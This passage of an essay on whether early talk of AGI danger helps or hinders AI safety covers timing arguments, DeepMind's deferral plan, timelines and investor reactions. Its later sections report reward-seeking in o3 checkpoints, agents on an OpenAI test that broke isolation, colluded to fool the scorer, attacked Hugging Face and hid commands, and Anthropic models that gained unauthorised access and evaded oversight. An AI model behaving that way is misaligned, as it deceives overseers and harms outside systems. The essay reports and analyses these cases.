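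Suppose an investor had given Goertzel $25 million for an AGI toddler within five years. The agreement would have included the toddler, his staff would have planned their time around it, and people would have asked other AGI groups when theirs would be ready. Nobody would have had to deliver safety research, because it was never promised. All this could happen even if Goertzel and the investor judged the risks accurately. This cycle, in which promises become obligations, therefore supports the claim about safety budgets better than the experiments on belief do. However, the evidence for it comes from case histories, which cannot show how common it is.

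### Wishful names and vague goals

AI researchers were also making promises through the names in their programs. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed this and other bad habits in his field, and admitted to having them himself. He complained about "wishful mnemonics", which Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* describes as names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of a program without evidence that the parts do what the names imply.

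For example, a program might represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking an item called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS item contains only its name. McDermott suggested replacing such names with meaningless symbols, such as G1073, to see whether the programmer "still admires his system". Yudkowsky adopted the test in *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences. A program that proves a difficult theorem passes, because renaming its parts doesn't affect the proof.

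McDermott also described a researcher who identifies the faults in version I of a program and then acts as if that were the same as writing version II, which discourages further research. Ireson-Paine, writing 33 years later, believed that this still happened. McDermott offered examples and jokes rather than counts, but he was an insider describing colleagues who had persuaded themselves. People who argue for discussing risks early allege something close to this.

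Both sides of the AGI dispute used suggestive names. "AGI toddler" implies that the system will grow up. "Friendly AI" names an unsolved problem after its solution. The word "drives" in Omohundro's warning about advanced AI suggests hunger and fear, although the argument assumes only a system that plans well.

Bender (2026) raises a related objection, that calling chess programs, translation software and protein-structure predictors "AI" makes separate tools look like one flexible intelligence. This objection is less persuasive now that a single model can translate, write software and do advanced mathematics.

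Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, apply similar criticism to the whole field's goal. They think talk of AGI worsens six traps, three of which apply directly to promotion. In the "illusion of consensus", people use the same term and wrongly assume they share a goal. A vague goal also encourages bad science, because researchers can fit almost any result to it afterwards. In the "goal lottery", incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal without enough scientific, engineering or social merit. One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which emphasises outperforming people at most economically valuable work. They think this reduces complex scientific and social questions to economic ones.

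They argue from examples and do not measure whether researchers who pursue AGI choose worse goals than others do. But the first trap is easy to recognise in the early AGI community, whose members worked on very different designs. An investor could agree to fund a founder's work on "AGI" while the two imagined different machines with different dangers. Discussing the risks would help expose this misunderstanding, because it is hard to explain how a machine could go wrong without describing what it is supposed to do.

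### One-sided warnings

Warnings can distort judgement too. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, texts about high risks lowered readers' estimates of benefits by more than texts about high benefits lowered their estimates of risks. This gives some support to Etzioni's worry about gloomy predictions. A reader who had overrated the benefits might end up closer to the truth, but only by luck, since a text about radioactive waste contains no information about how much electricity a power station produces.

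Warnings about AI seem to have modest effects. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still thought more likely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted from present harms, but does not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

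Campaigners also have doubts about warning of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that the public engages more with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. But they wanted to mobilise people, and a message can do that without making people's beliefs more accurate.

Experts may be harder to persuade. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the article. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

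Those who favour discussing AI risks early generally want people to hear about benefits and risks together, which the experiments with one-sided texts do not test. Efendic and colleagues had 192 people in their British sample read about both, but left them out of the analysis because a text covering both cannot show whether information about one changes people's judgement of the other.

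## Whether dangers can be usefully discussed before the systems exist

Littman called early work on AGI safety futile because nobody knew what AGI would look like, while Hibbard thought people could foresee some of the dangers anyway. Much of their disagreement depends on how far off AGI is, how long preparation takes, and how likely early work is to apply to the AGI that is eventually built. Putting numbers on these makes each side's assumptions easier to see.

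### When preparation has to start

The lead time for a danger is how long it takes to prepare for it. To be ready, people must start at least that long before the danger arrives. If AGI will arrive in 2050 and preparation takes 20 years, they must start by 2030.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long preparing for it will take. Suppose a planner in 2010 thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving before 2050 and a one-in-five chance of arriving before 2030. She thinks preparation will take between 10 and 30 years. If she plans for AGI in 2050 and 20 years of preparation, she will start in 2030, and there is a one-in-five chance that AGI will already exist. She will also be late if AGI arrives in 2050 and preparation takes 30 years. If being late is much worse than being early, this uncertainty is a reason to start sooner.

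But early work costs money, and some of it will turn out to be useless. Consider a funder in 2010 who can either start a safety programme immediately or wait until 2020. Preparation takes 20 years, so the early programme would be ready in 2030 and the late one in 2040. Starting early makes the difference if AGI arrives between those two dates. (If AGI arrives before 2030, neither programme is ready, although the early one is further along. The example ignores this advantage.)

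The figures are illustrative. The funder estimates a 10% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2040, and a 5% chance that the early work applies to the system actually built and prevents a disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion, and starting early costs an extra $500 million. The expected loss avoided is 10% × 5% × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, which is ten times the cost. The table shows how the result changes when one estimate changes and the others stay the same.

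| Estimate changed | Expected loss avoided | Cost of starting early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $500 million | Start |
| Chance of arrival in the period falls to 0.1% | $50 million | $500 million | Wait |
| Chance that early work applies falls to 0.1% | $100 million | $500 million | Wait |
| Loss falls to $50 billion | $250 million | $500 million | Wait |
| Cost rises to $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | Wait |

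Any of the four estimates can reverse the decision if it changes by more than a factor of ten. In the AGI dispute, people differed by far more than that about when AGI would arrive and whether early work would apply to it. They differed less about cost, since even the Singularity Institute's most ambitious plans came to a few million dollars a year. Someone who counts human extinction as the loss will put it far above $1 trillion, so waiting is better only if the two probabilities are tiny. But with a large enough loss, the same calculation would justify spending on almost any imaginable danger, so people need some reason for the probabilities they choose.

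Discussing a danger costs much less than researching it. Suppose a decade of lectures and panels costs $1 million and does a tenth as much good as the research. Even if there is only a 0.1% chance that the systems arrive, the expected benefit is $5 million. A person can therefore reject early research as a waste of money and still support early discussion, unless warnings do the harm that Huang and others describe.

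### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015, when Ng worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, he said, and he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. He repeated the comparison to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). He added in a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, that "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

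Ng was giving very low values for two of the estimates in the table, the chance that AGI arrives soon and the chance that early work applies to it. If either value was right, paying for safety research in 2015 was probably a mistake. Russell quotes a more sceptical report from AI100, a group that studies the future of AI. The report said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell complains that it gave no argument or evidence for this.

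Russell replied to Ng that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take. He also thought Ng's Mars comparison was false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting huge resources into AI. He suggested instead comparing AI to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought about what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

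The asteroid comparison shows that a distant date is not enough to justify waiting. It does not answer Littman's objection, because astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive and engineers know roughly what they must do about it. Russell's version of the Mars comparison is a better answer, because people planning the journey know they will need air even if nobody has designed the ship. But it applies only to needs as basic as air, and Littman could accept it and still doubt that anyone could design the air supply yet.

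A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* summarises a video of Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. According to the comment, LeCun did not think human-level AI was near, and he thought people should talk about the risks but not act on them yet.

### Which work is worth doing early

The value of early work also depends on its type. In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared how valuable different kinds of work on existential risk are when done early and when done late.

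The main reason to wait is what Toby Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to deal with it. Someone who spends ten years on one method of making AI safe may find that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more later.

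But some work is worth more if people do it early. Correcting a mistaken plan sooner saves more effort. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to proceed in stages, each depending on the one before, so adding people at the end cannot make up for lost years. Ord was least certain about the last reason.

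He cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the median date was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He thought that with that much time left, specific research might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while recruiting people or improving the overall plan could be worth ten times as much.

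Discussion can recruit people and reveal mistakes in a plan, so Ord's reasoning supports talking about AI risk early more strongly than it supports early technical research. He did want some early research, partly to make the subject respectable among academics and partly because a movement that stays too abstract is hard to sustain.

Ord later added a point from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AGI arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on its dangers, so each additional hour of work will have mattered more. This is a reason to hedge by doing more early research than the most likely arrival date would suggest. Ord had recommended spending the following decade mainly on recruitment and planning. That schedule leaves more than ten years for specific research if AGI arrives in the late 2030s, but only a few if it arrives in the late 2020s.

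### When it becomes too late to change course

Waiting teaches people more about a technology but can leave them less able to act on what they learn. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. In a statement quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he said that while people can still control a technology, they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, companies have invested in the technology and customers have organised their lives around it.

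In the funder's calculation, safety work that starts in 2020 is therefore more likely to apply to the real machine, but people may no longer be able to use what they learn. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a similar point about harms that spread quickly through a complex system. Early action based on limited information may prevent them, while waiting for much better information may mean that action doesn't work at all.

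To keep technology controllable, Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling also note that, even without detailed knowledge of a technology, people may be able to avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions. The outside reviewer in the earlier example of the two founders is a precaution of this kind. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two more recent suggestions for getting around the dilemma: keeping regulation flexible, or studying early on which futures are likely and what regulations people in them would accept.

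The history of other technologies suggests that the dilemma is real but not hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, examines forty years of risk management, mainly of environmental and safety risks. Control has worked best where people already understood how the harm happened, even if the technology was new, as when a new engine produces familiar pollutants. It has also worked where engineers built precaution into a small number of closely watched systems, such as nuclear power stations, and where scientific research itself created the risk.

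Dangers have been harder to control when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the size of the risk depends heavily on how people respond, and when the technology is a broad, poorly defined set of capabilities. AGI in 2010 fitted all three descriptions. The article adds that regulation usually arrives late even in the easier cases. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Late regulation counts as a success only if the damage is gradual and reversible, so anyone who expected a hard takeoff had good reason not to rely on the precedent.

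### Speculation and its costs

A discussion can start so early that it wastes people's attention. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises arguments that begin with a technology that might exist one day and go on to consequences that supposedly need attention now. The technology is improbable at the start of the argument but seems inevitable by the end. His main target was the debate over using nanotechnology to enhance human beings, but he also gives the example of arguing that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, people need to change their criminal codes to hold machines responsible.

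Promoters can use the same form of argument. Nordmann describes the claim that if science can extend life indefinitely, anyone who objects to the research is allowing people to die. Goertzel's remark about his grandmother has much the same structure.

Nordmann argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not waste it on incredible futures while current technologies need attention. Ng made a similar complaint in 2017, saying that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not reliably distract the public, which is some evidence against this, but the time of researchers and regulators may be scarcer than public attention.

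The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, arguing that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. She argued that people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, rather than on what is current or most likely. She also noted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough.

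The funder's calculation supports Roache, because a 10% chance of arrival was enough to justify starting. But Nordmann identified a real error that such calculations can fall into. If the funder starts treating arrival as certain, the expected benefit becomes ten times larger without any new evidence. Goertzel had accused the Singularity Institute's supporters of a similar slide from "possible" to "likely". People can avoid this error by stating their probabilities and giving reasons for them.

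Nordmann's example of a better argument is that the Netherlands will be under water if warming continues. This is also a claim about a possible future, but it makes people ask whether the present trend will continue and whether they can stop it. There was little comparable evidence about AGI in 2007, but there is much more now.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Muehlhauser warned in 2012 that a capable machine might pursue its goal in ways people disliked, including by getting around its designers' rules. Researchers can now look for such behaviour in real systems.

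Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards only what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

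In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

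A copy of the late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had therefore made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. Because these versions had no safety training, the figures do not show how the released o3 behaved.

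The result fits Muehlhauser's warning about behaviour better than it fits the theory behind it. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not in another, and they do not try to determine whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an AGI would have stable final goals at all, which is the question that divided Muehlhauser and Wang.

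### The attack on Hugging Face

The second case happened outside a controlled experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks) on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next.

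OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. But many of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software. One agent used this system to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days.

Much of this work was an organised attempt to fool the program that scored the test. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed that they mistakenly expected the scorer to read their records and reject improperly obtained answers. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, including attempts to alter the target software, the records and the scoring. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators concluded that the main aim was to find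 out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. This is relevant to the hidden tripwires Tallinn wanted in 2011. Karnofsky reasonably doubted that anyone could design them so early, but Tallinn was right that a machine might respond to the checks on its behaviour.

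The investigation's three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though these were often unreliable. The data was missing some activity by the agents under investigation, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. These limits affect the exact figures more than the main finding that agents broke out of their intended isolation and worked together to cheat.

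The incident does not confirm everything the early warnings predicted. Those warnings were mostly about a single, very powerful machine, whereas the incident involved a large group of agents, none close to superintelligent. Neither case shows whether a hard takeoff is likely.

### What the early thinkers got right and wrong

Early predictions should be judged by their failures as well as their successes. The Singularity Institute's hope for a provably Friendly design has fitted poorly with the way AI developed. Developers train a frontier model, which is a very large network, on data and then adjust it according to scores for its behaviour, rather than writing its goals by hand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to make AGI safe. It says researchers are far from understanding any model well enough to certify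 that it will produce only safe outputs. The plan uses methods that developers can apply quickly to existing systems, partly because stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. Companies have gone ahead without provable safety, though the paper still recommends some long-term research on formal methods and on the theory of agents.

Wang and Goertzel predicted much more accurately how people would learn about safety. Both expected the knowledge to come mainly from training and studying real systems. Nobody could have run the o3 experiment in 2012, because it required saved versions of a real model from different stages of its training. DeepMind's plan also relies on testing its methods repeatedly as models improve.

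Their hopes for training look less secure. The late version of o3, which had received more training than the early one, broke its promise more often when it had learned that the grader would reward doing so. Wang had warned that even a good education would not guarantee safety, and he could reply that reinforcement learning with an automatic grader is a poor education. Even so, the experiment shows that designing the training is itself a hard safety problem.

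Muehlhauser was right that people could study how machines learn human preferences before they knew how to build AGI. Developers now use people's judgements to train models. DeepMind's plan includes research on getting good judgements when a model can draw on knowledge that the person judging it lacks. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to help a human judge notice mistakes they would otherwise miss.

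One success does not show what share of early safety work proved useful, so the 5% in the funder's example remains a guess. But general warnings, such as the one about machines getting around rules, seem to have lasted better than detailed designs for a safe machine. This is roughly what one would expect from Littman's objection to specific mechanisms, and it suggests that discussing the dangers could be useful when it was still too early for most technical solutions.

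### DeepMind's version of waiting

Companies that take AGI seriously still postpone some safety work, as the DeepMind plan does. Legg, who co-wrote the plan, had wanted in 2009 to leave most safety work until a team was making serious progress.

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and then tightening the safeguards. They warn that premature rules can do more harm than good, and cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But developers cannot treat a danger to humanity this way, because it must not happen even once. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

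Under the plan, DeepMind therefore works immediately on severe risks that could arise from capabilities it can already foresee. It defers risks that would require capabilities not yet on the horizon, because it expects to design better protections once it knows how those capabilities arise. The deferred risks it names include those from superintelligence and from AI systems that edit their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Another is goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons or learns after training. Wang expected something similar in any intelligent machine.

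DeepMind sets two conditions for deferring some dangers. AI must not make large, sudden jumps in capability when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually, and safety research must speed up alongside capabilities research. If both hold, the company expects to see the deferred dangers coming in time to deal with them.

Waiting for signs of danger can fail even without a sudden jump in capabilities, if AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose a dangerous capability takes three years to develop after its first signs appear, and researchers need two years to prepare for it. They can safely wait for the signs. If AI then doubles the speed of capabilities research but not safety research, the capability arrives in 18 months and the researchers are six months late. If safety research also doubles in speed, they need only one year and are ready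 in time.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that the plan was an "admirable effort" but much more was needed. He thought people were far closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it. DeepMind's safety team has kept the plan, and Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still call it the best statement of their overall vision.

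DeepMind's approach also shows that a company can discuss a danger while postponing research on it. DeepMind tells readers that superintelligence could pose dangers the company does not yet know how to address, and explains why it is leaving them for later. A small AGI project in 2010 could have told its investors the same thing without having a solution.

### How close AGI looks now

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that publicly available models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

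METR also estimates how long time horizons take to double, and this trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one kind of systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. Time horizons alone cannot show when AI will match people at most mental work, because the tasks cover only part of it.

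AI is also speeding up the research that produces better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

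This is close to the doubling in the example above. Fast progress can still be smooth, so this does not violate DeepMind's condition about sudden jumps. But now a company that defers risks needs its safety research to go about twice as fast too. DeepMind expected AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates at first, since they share tasks such as running experiments. It said it might have to invest more in applying AI to safety research if capabilities research sped up much more.

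These measurements make Ng's "hundreds of years" look very unlikely. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord wrote in March 2026 that it was already debatable whether AGI had arrived, although his own standard for AGI was somewhat higher. He was more interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it was 2038, but he put 80% of the probability between three and 100 years away, so he did not rule out a very long wait. His forecast predates METR's November results, which Mowshowitz says led many people to expect AGI sooner.

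Forecasts that now count as long would once have counted as short. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "short" timelines used to mean 10 to 20 years, and that people who held them argued for starting work immediately because preparation could take so long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI within 30 years and thought it was too early to start. Many of today's sceptics expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. If preparation takes 20 years, as in the funder's example, it should already have begun even by these sceptics' forecasts.

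Legg and Wang's early forecasts put roughly human-level AI between 2025 and 2030, much sooner than Ng's forecast, yet both men wanted to leave much of the safety work until later. If that work needed 20 years of lead time, people would have had to start between about 2005 and 2010, before anyone had a system to study.

Ord compares policymakers who treat uncertainty as permission to delay with a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He expects most of the uncertainty about AI to last until the events happen, when only crude responses will be possible. He also advises against giving the public a single date. People tend to treat a named year as a promise, and if nothing happens that year, they may dismiss the danger too.

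## What talk of danger does to investment

The rich people Goertzel approached around 2010 held back because they doubted AGI would work, so he never learned whether they would have funded it if they had believed it would work but might kill them. Other investors soon faced that choice, because several founders of AGI companies had said publicly that AGI could be catastrophic before they sought funding.

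### DeepMind's first backers

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman has recalled that the front page of their business plan promised to build AGI safely and ethically. Legg was blunter in a written interview posted on LessWrong in June 2011, where he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely it was to end very badly, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

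The company's first big backer was Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal who also gave money to the Singularity Institute. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Institute's 2010 Summit and met Thiel at a party at his house. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Thiel's firm provided £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Tallinn also invested, and has described investing in AI companies as a way to gain a say over safety and replace investors who care less about it. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, met Hassabis in 2012 and invested too. He told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could be dangerous, and not for the return.

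Thiel later told *Vanity Fair* that a DeepMind investor had joked, as he left a meeting, that he ought to shoot Hassabis on the spot because it was the last chance to save the human race. These investors evidently knew about the danger and invested anyway, and Musk and Tallinn did so partly because of it.

But all three were unusual investors who already knew the argument about danger and took AGI seriously, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a pension fund or the people who turned Goertzel down. Investors who heard of the danger and said no are also hard to learn about, because investors rarely announce the deals they refused, founders seldom publish their rejections, and a project that never found money may leave no records.

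### OpenAI and Altman's remark

OpenAI's founders used the danger as a reason to raise money. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public when Musk later sued OpenAI. That December, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion from donors including Thiel, Hoffman and Amazon's cloud-computing business.

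Donors gave OpenAI much less than they had pledged. OpenAI later said that Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Fear of AI does not seem to explain the shortfall. Musk left in 2018 after a dispute over control, and the remaining leaders decided they needed billions of dollars for computing, more than they expected to raise from donations.

In 2019 they set up a company that could take investment. Its operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. It also said that the mission took precedence over profit, and that the company might never make any. Microsoft still invested, and by February 2026 its $13.8 billion had bought it 27% of the restructured company, according to Fortune (2026). However, a warning that investors might lose their money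 is much more ordinary than a warning that they might lose their lives. Some investors may even have taken the line about money after AGI as a boast.

Fortune reports that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times over nine annual tax filings and removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form. OpenAI says it rephrased the mission. A company that depends on investors may well say less about danger, but the filings do not show that any investor asked for the change.

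In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. The compliment was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that nobody should build AGI without knowing how to make it safe.

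Altman's remark supports the view that warning about AGI promotes it, but he mixed two kinds of help. Yudkowsky's arguments may have persuaded people that AGI was possible and important. His organisation also ran a conference where people who wanted to build AGI could meet Thiel, and it could have done that without mentioning extinction. Hassabis's talk at the 2010 Summit was about using neuroscience to build AGI. Thiel's investment therefore shows that a community worried about AGI helped to fund it, but not that he invested because of the worry.

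### Anthropic's private fundraising

Anthropic is a better test, because its leaders have warned about AI for years while raising money from many kinds of investor. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, that year. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave heavily to work on existential risk, led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. As at DeepMind, much of the early money came from people who already worried about AI.

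In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Quartz (2026) notes that $15 billion of this came from earlier commitments by large cloud-computing companies. Three months before, investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

During these years Amodei had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings clearly did not stop Anthropic from raising money, though they may have cost it some. The company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May and growing very fast, which is enough to explain why investors wanted shares. If Amodei's warnings had lowered the price by 10%, nobody could have noticed, because the valuation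 had just multiplied by two and a half.

Warnings about AI risk may also have a benefit that the public record doesn't show. Anthropic courts business customers by presenting itself as the careful AI company, and some of them may have chosen it because it talks about risk. If so, the warnings produced part of the revenue that confuses the comparison.

One cost is easier to see, though it came from Anthropic's conduct rather than from talk of danger. The company refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September.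 Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. Founders risk much less by only talking about danger than by turning down business because of it.

### What Anthropic told the public

In June 2026, Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its share-offering documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. In September, one of its researchers resigned and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. In response, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied the risk factors, the section of a US share-offering document that lists what could harm the investment.

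Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in the filing Anthropic published on 26 October, or about 28%, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which had sold shares to the public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors, or at most 15%.

Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not use appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the full passage, in which Anthropic adds that misuse, weaponisation or a high degree of autonomy would increase the danger. The statement is more guarded than the headlines it prompted, because Anthropic reports a concern without saying how likely it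 thinks the outcome is.

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and looked at a person's private information. The company said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its models were getting better at avoiding oversight, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the list of risks the wildest in the history of such filings.

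Anthropic also said that if any company's frontier AI caused a serious incident, the public backlash and new rules could hurt Anthropic financially, even if its own models were not involved. Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. Investors can use statements like these because they connect the danger to money.

Investors can learn less from the length of the risk section. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors from Anthropic and 15,600 from Meta, but also 50,400 from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers that nobody expects to threaten civilisation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) cites Jay Ritter, a University of Florida economist who studies new share offerings, as saying that sprawling lists of risks are common. An investor used to such lists may skim past the warning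 about humanity to reach the one about data centres.

Anthropic placed the benefits more prominently. The filing's introduction says that AI could speed up science, greatly increase economic growth and help cure major diseases. In Anthropic's video for investors, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" if developers got AI right, and added that the company had to manage the risks carefully (see Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)). This is close to what Hibbard asked for in 2012, which was for a promoter to mention danger to a mass audience, but an investor who watched only the video would have heard far more about the benefits than the risks.

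### How investors responded

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for between $70 and $78 each, but strong demand allowed it to charge $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the $83 sale price, on a day when US share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

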